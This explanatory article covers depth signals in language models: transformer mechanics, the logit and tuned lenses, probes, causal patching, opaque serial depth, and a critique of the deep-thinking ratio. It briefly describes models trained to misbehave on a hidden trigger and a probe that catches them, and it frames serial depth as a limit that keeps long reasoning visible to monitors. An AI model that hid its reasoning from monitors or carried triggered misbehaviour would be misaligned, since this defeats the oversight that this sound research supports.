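# Measuring how deeply a language model processes a question from its internal activations, and whether this reveals careful or shallow answers

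## How a language model produces an answer and what can be read from inside it

A depth signal is a number, computed from a language model's internal activity, that researchers take as a sign of how much computation went into an answer. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer a question by continuing the text piece by piece. The finished text shows little about how the model produced it, because the same correct sentence can result from many dependent internal steps or from a shortcut, such as completing a familiar phrase. Researchers have therefore turned to activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from question to answer, and have proposed several depth signals based on them. Their results conflict, even on whether more internal computation goes with better or worse answers. Part of the conflict comes from what such signals can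 measure, which depends on how the model works.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, 2020).

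The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that model and 96 in its successor GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The attention block compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens, never later ones, and uses the matches to weight the information it brings in from them. The feed-forward block (also called an MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, links this block to the retrieval of stored facts.

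Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

so the vector at the top of the stack equals the original embedding plus everything that every layer has added. Whatever one layer adds stays available to the later ones unless one of them adds the opposite and cancels it.

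After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The system picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the whole model again to produce the next token.

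Every token in a standard transformer goes through every layer. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (Mohammed, 2026) describes this as wasteful, since a common token in a predictable context goes through as many layers as a rare one in a novel construction. Because the number of layers never varies, a depth signal can only show how the model used them, such as whether the late layers still changed the prediction or left it nearly as it was.

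Some transformers relax the fixed depth. Mohammed trained very small ones with learned gates that can weaken a layer's contribution token by token. The gates let through 34% of the contributions on average when the task was copying a sequence, and 73% when it was sorting. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) lists larger systems of this kind, including FlexiDepth, which varies the number of layers per token and often uses few of them for formulaic text. One practical obstacle has held such designs back. A token that skips the deep layers leaves nothing stored there for later tokens to attend to, as *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains. Depth-recurrent models vary depth in another way, by applying one block of layers a variable number of times.

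A standard model can instead compute more by writing more. Each token in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, takes one further pass through all the layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in a Google DeepMind paper, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, that a transformer can carry a result from its late layers back to its early ones only by writing it down as a token. Within one pass, the architecture limits the serial depth, which is the longest chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. The length of an answer therefore reflects the number of passes, while a depth signal describes what happened inside them, and one can rise while the other falls.

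### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Because every layer adds to the same vector, one can apply the output step after any layer. This method is called the logit lens, and nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT*. It is equivalent to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

A toy model makes the procedure concrete. Its vocabulary has three words, "Rome", "Paris" and "the", and its vectors have two numbers. The score for "Rome" is the first number plus the second, the score for "Paris" is the first minus the second, and the score for "the" is minus the first. The first number therefore separates city names from "the", and the second separates the two cities. Given "The Colosseum is in", the model's three layers might do the following (percentages rounded):

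| Stage | Vector | Rome | Paris | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (−1, 0) | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| Layer 1 adds (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Layer 2 adds (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Layer 3 adds (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 84% | 11% | 4% |

Only the bottom row is the model's real output. The lens supplies the rest.

Real models show similar progressions. Alammar (2021), in *Finding the Words to Say*, gave the six-layer model DistilGPT2 a row of 1s separated by commas. The token "1" ranked 31st after the first layer, 7th after the second, 5th after the third, and first from the fourth layer on. The last layer then cut its probability from nearly 100% to about 60%, so a late layer can lower the confidence of a prediction without replacing it. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist often found a good guess well before the last layer. But when the model had to repeat the word "plasma"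 from an identical phrase a few words earlier, the right token appeared only in the last layers. Most people would consider this an easy prediction, so a prediction that appears late is not necessarily a difficult one.

### Measuring uncertainty and distance

Four quantities recur in this research, and each has a value in the toy model. They are given in bits here, but papers that use natural logarithms report them in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats.

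Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the vocabulary, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and 1.58 bits when three tokens share it equally. The toy model's prediction has an entropy of 1.28 bits after layer 2 and 0.76 after layer 3. The negative log-likelihood of a single token, −log p, grows as that token becomes less probable. In the final distribution it is 0.25 bits for "Rome" and 4.57 for "the".

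The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q by the sum Σ P log(P/Q). If P is the toy model's final prediction, the divergence is 1.42 bits when Q is the prediction after layer 1 and 0.46 bits when Q is the prediction after layer 2. The order of P and Q matters, since swapping them in the layer 1 comparison gives 1.94 bits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by averaging P and Q into a midpoint distribution, taking the KL divergence of each from that midpoint, and averaging the two results. It always lies between 0 and log 2, which is one bit (*Beyond Entropy*, 2026). For the toy model, it is 0.36 bits after layer 1 and 0.12 bits after layer 2.

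The divergence of 0.12 means that the prediction after layer 2 is already close to the final one by this measure, even though it is still split evenly between two cities, one of them wrong. Any signal that counts a prediction as settled once the divergence drops below a threshold, such as the deep-thinking ratio in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), can therefore count it as settled before the model has selected an answer.

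### Where the lens misreads, and the tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers store information in the format the output step expects. Suppose a second toy model represents "some city" after layer 2 as (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), for both the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower. Its third layer then adds (1, 0) for the Colosseum and (1, −2) for the Eiffel Tower, which produces the correct final answers, Rome and Paris. At layer 2, the logit lens gives "Rome" 67% for both prompts, even though the vector is the same for both and so cannot contain any information about which city is right.

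Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, documented such failures in real models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their sample text. It was also systematically biased toward some words. Averaged over many texts, its predictions diverged from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the same measure between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

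The tuned lens addresses this problem by adding a translator before the output step. Each layer's translator consists of a matrix and a constant vector, which convert that layer's vector into the format of the last layer. The model stays frozen while training minimises the KL divergence between the translated prediction and the model's final output. In the second toy model, with both prompts equally common, the best translator would give each city 48%, which is a fair description of what the vector contains.

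Any conclusion about depth depends heavily on the choice of lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the raw lens decoded middle layers with an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned lens. In one example from that paper, the computation behind a completion became visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers favour mostly frequent tokens under the tuned lens but mostly rarer ones under the raw lens.

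The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can detect signs of the eventual answer before the model's own layers have computed it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate steps more than the raw lens does. The tuned lens may therefore show a prediction too early, while the raw lens may show it too late. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates the average effect that changing a layer's vector would have on the model's current or later outputs. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares it with the logit lens on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, whereas the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21.

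### Probes, correlations and causal tests

A lens translates activations into next-token predictions. Researchers look for other properties, such as whether an answer is correct, by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for the property.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team built a detector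 from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. It identified the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so a standard check is to retrain it on randomly assigned labels. If accuracy falls only from 90% to 85%, most of the original accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

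Much of the evidence on depth signals consists of Pearson correlations. The coefficient r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Chen and colleagues found an average r of −0.544 between response length and accuracy for one setting of the model GPT-OSS-120B, meaning that longer responses tended to be wrong more often. They sorted responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which hides the scatter among individual responses and usually moves r further from zero. The result can also depend on the method used to read predictions from a model's layers. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which a model's top prediction stopped changing and compared it with how late in training the model had learned each example. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with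 the logit lens.

Even a reliable correlation doesn't establish cause. Hard questions may lead to both longer responses and more errors, without length causing any of the errors. A causal test avoids this problem by changing one thing inside the model and rerunning the rest of the computation.

The simplest such test is to skip a layer, leaving out what it adds. If the first toy model skips layer 3, the probability of "Rome" falls from 84% to 47%; if it skips layer 1, the probability falls only to 79%. (These figures hold the other layers' additions fixed. In a real model, later layers' additions would change too, because those layers take the altered vector as input.) A finer test is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues take a vector from the model's run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and insert it into a run on the matching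 sentence about the Colosseum, which switches the output from "Rome" to "Paris". *J-Space* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model's answer to the question about the web-spinning animal's legs changed from 8 to 6.

Since the two runs differ only in the intervention, the intervention must have caused the change in output, which a correlation could not establish. However, such swaps often fail. In a broader set of trials that *J-Space* reports, they produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. An unchanged output also does not prove that a component was unused, because another part of the network may hold the same information. And an intervention can push the model into a state that never arises in normal use, so when Belrose and colleagues tested the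 tuned lens, they replaced parts of the activations with average values instead of setting them to zero. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's own output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at the layer they plotted.

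## What "deep", "careful" and "shallow" can mean for a model

In a language model, depth, care and correctness can each occur without the others. Names such as "deep-thinking ratio" imply that they go together, because in ordinary speech a deep thinker is also careful and usually right. Whether a depth signal reveals anything about the care behind an answer depends on which of the three it measures and how they are related.

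The contrast between deep and shallow processing comes from psychology. *Levels of Processing* (Craik and Lockhart, 1972) proposed that people analyse what they perceive in stages, from physical features such as lines and pitch up to meaning, and that memories last longer the further this analysis goes. "Depth" meant the degree of semantic or cognitive analysis, although Craik and Lockhart thought "spread" might describe the later stages better. *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory* (Craik and Tulving, 1975) tested the idea by asking people a question about each word in a list and then giving them an unannounced memory test. Among words for which the answer was yes, participants recognised 18% when the question had been whether the word was in capital letters and 96% when it had been whether the word fitted a given sentence.

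Craik and Tulving also admitted that the theory becomes circular without an independent measure of depth, because researchers can label anything that people remember well as deeply processed. A 2002 retrospective with the same main title, *Levels of processing*, was still discussing how to measure depth thirty years later. Depth signals can be circular in the same way. If the only evidence that a signal measures thinking is that it correlates with correct answers, that correlation can't also be used to show that thinking goes with correct answers.

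### Eight notions that run together

| Notion | Meaning | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth allowed | The longest chain of dependent steps the model can run without writing anything down | The architecture |
| Depth used | How much of that chain the answer actually depended on | One answer, or one token of it |
| Breadth | How widely the network spreads or shares activity or information at a given moment | One moment of the computation |
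| Length | The number of tokens of written reasoning | The text |
| Difficulty | How often a given solver fails, or how much work success takes | A question together with a solver |
| Confidence | How much probability the model gives to its own output | The output distribution |
| Care | Checking a candidate answer and weighing alternatives, in a way that could change the answer | The process behind an answer |
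| Quality | Whether the answer is correct, complete and well argued | The answer |

Care, in this sense, requires a particular kind of computation, so it differs from depth used. It doesn't require a feeling of effort or concern. A model that multiplies two large numbers without writing out its work may need many dependent steps but never consider a second answer. "Shallow" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the model used few steps, wrote little or checked nothing.

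Confidence and length are the easiest of the eight to measure, but neither reliably indicates quality. Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science questions and found that length correlated negatively with accuracy on average (r = −0.594). But for GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting, the correlation was +0.871 on one mathematics competition, meaning that longer answers were more often right. The correlation between accuracy and the average log-probability of the tokens, a common measure of confidence, ranged from −0.857 to 0.984.

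### The depth an architecture allows

Serial depth has the most exact definition of the eight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed it to support the safety argument that reasoning too long for one pass has to be written out as text, which people can monitor. They call the quantity opaque serial depth because it counts only steps that produce nothing readable.

The definition uses a computation graph, in which every node performs one simple operation. An operation may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of the graph is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that don't depend on each other run in parallel, so four simultaneous multiplications add only 1 to the depth. Adding four numbers requires a depth of 2, because the graph can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.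 Adding n numbers requires a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products (2) and applies the same function (1), which makes 4.
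- The output unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total depth is 9, although the network performs 47 operations. With 4,096 units in each hidden layer instead of four, it would perform about 34 million operations, but its depth, counted the same way, would be only 29. Depth therefore measures the length of the chain of steps and hardly reflects the amount of work done in parallel.

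Different graphs can compute the same function, so the depth of a function f is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all graphs of reasonable size that compute f, of the length of the longest path

The size limit excludes enormous lookup tables, which could replace any computation with a short one. Opaque serial depth is a version of depth that counts only the steps between nodes marked as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, every written token is such a node, so the count restarts at each token.

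Finding the shallowest graph is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds from whatever graph the researchers could construct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 by hand for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, while their automatic calculator gave 5,728. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,954 for the same model. Their version of the measure, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows a node to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several operations can merge into one. A single figure therefore means little without figures for other models calculated under the same rules.

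For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For the largest GPT-2, which accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 48 × (44 + 10 + 17) = 3,408. Doubling the text length would add only 48. Since the count restarts at every token, a response of ten thousand tokens has almost the same opaque serial depth as a response of ten.

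The figure depends far more on which nodes count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces text by revising a whole block over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. If the intermediate drafts count as interpretable, its depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). If they don't, its depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which is usually 12 to 16 but can reach 48. Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such questions by looking at training. Broadly, they count a token as interpretable if the model first learned its meaning from human-readable material and nobody has since turned it into a code for something else. Ordinary later training doesn't change this status, even if it makes the written reasoning illegible. If a model instead feeds its internal vectors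 back into its first layer without writing any tokens, there are no interpretable tokens between rounds, so a thousand rounds would multiply its depth by a thousand.

None of these figures describes an individual answer. The calculation needs only the architecture and the planned training and use, so a company can do it before training begins. A question about the capital of France and an olympiad problem go through the same 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B. Applying the definition to one question at a time would not help, because depth is a property of a function, which covers all possible inputs. For one fixed input, a graph that outputs the stored answer needs no steps, so the minimum depth would be zero for every question, however hard.

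If a task needs more dependent steps than a model can perform in one pass, and the model still answers correctly without writing anything first, it must have recalled the answer, guessed it or found a shortcut. But if the task fits within that limit, the model may have either worked out the answer or recalled it, and the limit cannot show which.

A high limit does not guarantee much capacity for reasoning either. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers runs two normalisation routines, which repeatedly rescale a small table of numbers. Each routine adds 100 steps to the model's depth, and together they add 12,200, the largest part of the total. But each routine works on only 16 numbers from earlier layers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot do any reasoning of its own. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

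### Five hard cases

The remaining notions are harder to pin down with a formula, but particular cases show how they separate.

A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" at once. The answer is short, confident and correct, and it needs no checking. A signal of computation could reasonably be low here without indicating a problem. Chen and colleagues likewise note that, under their own measure, tokens whose predictions settle early are not worse as a result.

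In contrast, a random string of digits is hard to predict but requires almost no computation. If every digit is equally likely, the best prediction gives each one a probability of 10%. The negative log-likelihood is then 3.32 bits per digit, and more computation cannot reduce it. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) uses this example to argue that the difficulty of predicting a token is a poor guide to the computation behind it. The paper's alternative measure, PHi loss, is low both for random data and for memorised sequences, which are easy to predict.

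Memorisation also complicates the idea of a hard question. Suppose two people are asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and both immediately reply "5,050". One is an expert who applies the formula n(n + 1)/2, while the other has seen the answer in a book. Their answers match in length and quality, but if the question changes to the numbers from 1 to 130, the expert answers 8,515 almost as quickly, whereas the other person has nothing to recall. Similarly, a model that has seen a competition problem and its solution during training may only have to retrieve the answer, even though the problem is hard for anyone who has to solve it.

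As the expert shows, a quick answer can still be a deep one. Craik and Lockhart observed that people process familiar pictures and sentences to a deep level faster than less meaningful material, so speed alone does not reveal depth. Language models can also learn to process more in less time. Sheffield and colleagues describe a training method that teaches a model to do several steps of written reasoning in a single pass. The written reasoning gets shorter, but the architecture stays the same, and so does the limit it sets on depth. Each pass may therefore use more of the available depth.

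Finally, a model may write a long proof that is wrong. If it makes a false assumption in the second line and then derives three pages of algebra from it without a mistake, the proof may well have taken a lot of computation. The model may also be confident of nearly every token, since each line follows from the one before. It may even write "let me verify this" and recheck the algebra, which shows some care, but never check the assumption that makes the proof fail.

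### From signal to care in three premises

The claim that a depth signal reveals careful answers, and that careful answers are better, rests on three premises:

1. A higher signal means that the model used more computation.
2. More computation means more care.
3. More care means a better answer.

Chen and colleagues "posit" that a prediction which settles early involved less thinking. They compare their measure with accuracy but do not separately test whether it tracks computation. Better evidence would come from tasks with a known number of necessary steps. For example, a model could read a list of who reports to whom in a company and then name the person two, four or eight levels above a given employee. If the lists and answers are equally long, a signal of computation should rise with the number of levels. It should stay low on random strings and recited passages. Skipping the layers that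 the signal identifies as important should also damage the model's answers more when the signal is high. The premise would be doubtful if the signal rose just as much for simple copying, or if it depended mainly on the lens used to read the predictions. Both are plausible, given the late appearance of "plasma" in GPT-2 and the reversed correlation that Belrose and colleagues found when they changed lenses.

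Even a perfect measure of a model's computation might not measure how carefully it processes a question. Craik and Tulving faced a similar problem when they used the time people took to answer questions about words as a measure of how deeply the words were processed. In their first experiments, questions about meaning took longer to answer and led to better memory. They then designed a slow but shallow task, in which participants decided whether a word matched a pattern of consonants and vowels, such as CCVVC for "brain". When the answer was yes, this took 1.70 seconds on average, compared with 0.83 seconds for deciding whether a word fitted a sentence. But participants later recognised only 57% of the words from the slower task and 82% of those from the faster one. Craik and Tulving concluded that memory depended on the kind of processing rather than the time it took.

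The corresponding test for a language model would compare a long calculation that involves no choices with a short question that has a tempting wrong answer. If the signal is higher for the calculation, it probably reflects the amount of work rather than the weighing of alternatives. To support the premise more directly, researchers would need to find a rejected alternative in the model's activations, strengthen it by patching, and observe that the final answer changes. They would also need to show that such alternatives occur more often when the signal is high.

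Care improves an answer only if the model's checks can detect its errors. A model that has learned a false date will probably confirm it when checking against its own memory. Checking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy first rises and then falls as written reasoning gets longer, but longer reasoning is not necessarily more careful, so this is weak evidence against the premise that care improves answers. A decisive experiment would compare a model's accuracy on the same questions when it is made to check its answers and when it is prevented from checking them.

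The premises are plausible as tendencies, but the conclusion doesn't follow from tendencies as it would from strict rules. If the signal correlates with computation at r = 0.6, and computation correlates with care at r = 0.6, the correlation between signal and care could be anything from −0.28 to 1. Researchers therefore have to measure the signal and care together, because finding a moderate correlation for each link doesn't establish the conclusion.

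A correlation between a signal and accuracy can mislead in the other direction too, by hiding a real benefit. In the following invented example, care makes answers more accurate on easy and on hard questions alike, but the model applies it mostly to the hard ones:

| Questions | Correct with care | Correct without care |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
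| All | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

Taken together, the careful answers are right far less often, so a signal that detected care perfectly would correlate negatively with accuracy. Two studies could disagree about whether more internal computation goes with better answers just because one mixes easy and hard questions and the other does not. Comparing several answers by the same model to the same question removes this problem because it holds difficulty constant.

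## How late a prediction settles: the deep-thinking ratio

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in a response for which the model's prediction comes close to its final form only in the last layers. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Virginia and Google, introduced it in February 2026 in a paper that appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, the same year. In a summary for lay readers, they describe it as a way to tell whether an AI is "genuinely thinking hard rather than just being wordy". In their tests, responses with higher ratios were usually more accurate. How much this result supports their claim depends on how they calculated the ratio and measured its link with accuracy.

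### Calculating the ratio

For a model with L layers, the calculation has five steps for each token:

1. Apply the logit lens after every layer ℓ, which gives a prediction p(ℓ).
2. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence D(ℓ) between p(ℓ) and the final prediction p(L). At the last layer it is always zero.
3. At each layer, record the lowest divergence so far. This running minimum can fall from one layer to the next but never rise.
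4. Find the settling depth, which is the first layer where the running minimum is no greater than a threshold g.
5. Count the token as a "deep-thinking token" if its settling depth is at least ρL, rounded up, where ρ is a fraction between 0 and 1.

The ratio is the number of deep-thinking tokens divided by the number of tokens in the response. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5 and ρ to 0.85. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, so a token counts if it settles in layers 31 to 36. (In an earlier version of the paper, the pseudocode drew this boundary differently from the equations. The current version uses the same rule in both.)

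The equations don't give the base of the logarithm, but the experiments imply base 2. Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of g = 0.75. With natural logarithms, the divergence cannot exceed 0.693, so at that threshold every token would settle at the first layer and every response would have a ratio of zero.

### An example with ten layers

Suppose a ten-layer model writes "The sum is 13". The table gives invented divergences from the final prediction, in bits.

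| Layer | "The" | "sum" | "is" | "13" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Settling depth** | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

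Since 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, only layers 9 and 10 count as late. "13" is the only token that settles there, so the ratio is 1 in 4, or 25%. With natural logarithms, the same threshold of 0.5 would equal 0.72 bits, so "13" would settle at layer 8 and the ratio would be zero.

The prediction for "is" gets within 0.40 bits of its final form at layer 3, moves away again, and returns only at the last layer. It still counts as settled at layer 3, because the running minimum never rises above 0.40 after that. Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but it has no effect on the result, because it always first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself.

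*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every later layer. Under this rule, "is" settles at layer 10, and the ratio in the example doubles to 50%.

Chen and colleagues illustrate their rule with a GPT-OSS-120B response to a science question. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly early layers, while the answer, "13", and the tokens after "+" and "=" settled late. After "13" first appeared, repetitions of it settled in progressively earlier layers.

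### How close counts as settled

A threshold of g = 0.5 bits is loose enough that an earlier prediction can count as settled while another word is still more likely. If the final prediction gives one word a probability of 100%, an earlier prediction counts as settled once it gives that word about 29%. The required probability is about 58% for g = 0.25 and 10% for g = 0.75. In the toy model that ends by predicting "Rome", the prediction after layer 1 already counts as settled, although its most likely word is still "the".

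Chen and colleagues compared these three thresholds on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. With g = 0.25, accuracy rose less clearly with the ratio than at 0.5 or 0.75. They suggest that the lower threshold counts tokens that took little computation. Changing ρ between 0.8 and 0.95 shifted the ratios, but accuracy still rose with them.

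The paper's explanation of ρ contradicts its equations. According to the text, a lower ρ is stricter and reduces the ratio. Under the equations, a lower ρ counts more layers as late, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. In a 36-layer model, for example, ρ = 0.8 counts the last eight layers as late, and ρ = 0.95 only the last two. A few lines later, the paper correctly describes 0.9 and 0.95 as the restrictive values.

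The choice of distance matters more than either setting. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with two alternatives and correlated the resulting ratios with accuracy on two mathematics competitions:

| Distance from the final layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between the layers' vectors | 0.633 | 0.172 |
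| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

With the KL divergence, a higher ratio went with worse answers on AIME 2025. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the measure's asymmetry and numerical instability. The threshold may also have contributed, because they kept it at 0.5 for all three distances. When the final prediction is certain, a KL divergence of 0.5 bits requires the earlier prediction to give the final word a probability of about 71%, compared with 29% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The model performed the same computation in all three cases, so the sign of the correlation is weak evidence about that computation unless there is an independent reason to prefer one distance.

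The raw logit lens that Chen and colleagues use poses a similar problem, because it may show a prediction in a later layer than the one where the model forms it.

### The correlation with accuracy

The main experiment covered eight model variants. Six came from running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1. Each variant answered questions from four benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA-Diamond), giving 32 settings.

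Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses to every question. In each setting, they sorted the responses by ratio into five equal groups, calculated the average accuracy of each group, and correlated the five accuracies with the ratio. One year's AIME has 30 questions, so each of its groups contains 150 responses. They averaged the results over 30 random seeds and tested other signals in the same way:

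| Signal | Average r | Lowest and highest r | Negative settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | −0.657 to 0.976 | 2 of 32 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | −0.532 to 0.996 | 3 |
| Shortness of the response | 0.594 | −0.871 to 0.989 | 3 |
| Low entropy | 0.571 | −0.801 to 0.995 | 4 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 | −0.857 to 0.984 | 5 |
| Low perplexity | 0.219 | −0.795 to 0.994 | 10 |

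Self-certainty measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. An earlier version of the paper gave the ratio's average as 0.683.

The ratio has the highest average correlation, but the correlation varies widely across models and benchmarks. Over the four benchmarks, it averages 0.88 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. The average for each benchmark ranges from 0.45 on AIME 2024 to 0.87 on GPQA-Diamond. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the correlation is 0.855 on AIME 2025 but −0.657 on AIME 2024, even though these are two editions of the same competition.

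Longer responses tend to be correct less often, so preferring short ones does almost as well as using the deep-thinking ratio. The lay summary's claim that the ratio tracks correct answers "far more reliably" than length does is true only if one expects longer responses to be better.

Even this remaining advantage comes from a single model variant. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, longer responses were more often right on three of the four benchmarks, so preferring short ones failed badly. In the 28 settings without this variant, the average correlation is 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the ratio. Chen and colleagues object that reversing the sign of length is "purely post hoc", and the low-effort variant shows the risk of assuming that shorter is better. But they also recommend their own threshold after comparing its results with those of other thresholds on a setting from the main experiment.

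### What a correlation of five averages can show

Averaging responses within groups removes the scatter among them, so even a tiny effect can look like a perfect correlation. Suppose 1,000 responses form five groups of 200, with accuracies of 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%. The five averages lie on a straight line, so r = 1. But across individual responses, the correlation between group number and correctness is only 0.03, and the best group is just four percentage points more accurate than the worst.

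A high correlation between group averages is compatible with a small difference in accuracy, as results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking may illustrate. Chen and colleagues report correlations of 0.634 to 0.950 between shortness and accuracy for this model, which suggests that length matters a great deal. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted the same model's responses to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, into ten groups by length. The longest responses were 84.4% accurate, only a few points below the best group. The two studies used different questions, which could also explain the contrast.

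Published correlations for other signals can be much lower. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.197 to 0.367 between accuracy and TokenProbe, a score of token confidence, across five models. Because TokenProbe is a different signal, the gap doesn't show how much grouping inflates the correlation for the deep-thinking ratio. Computing that correlation over individual responses would show this directly.

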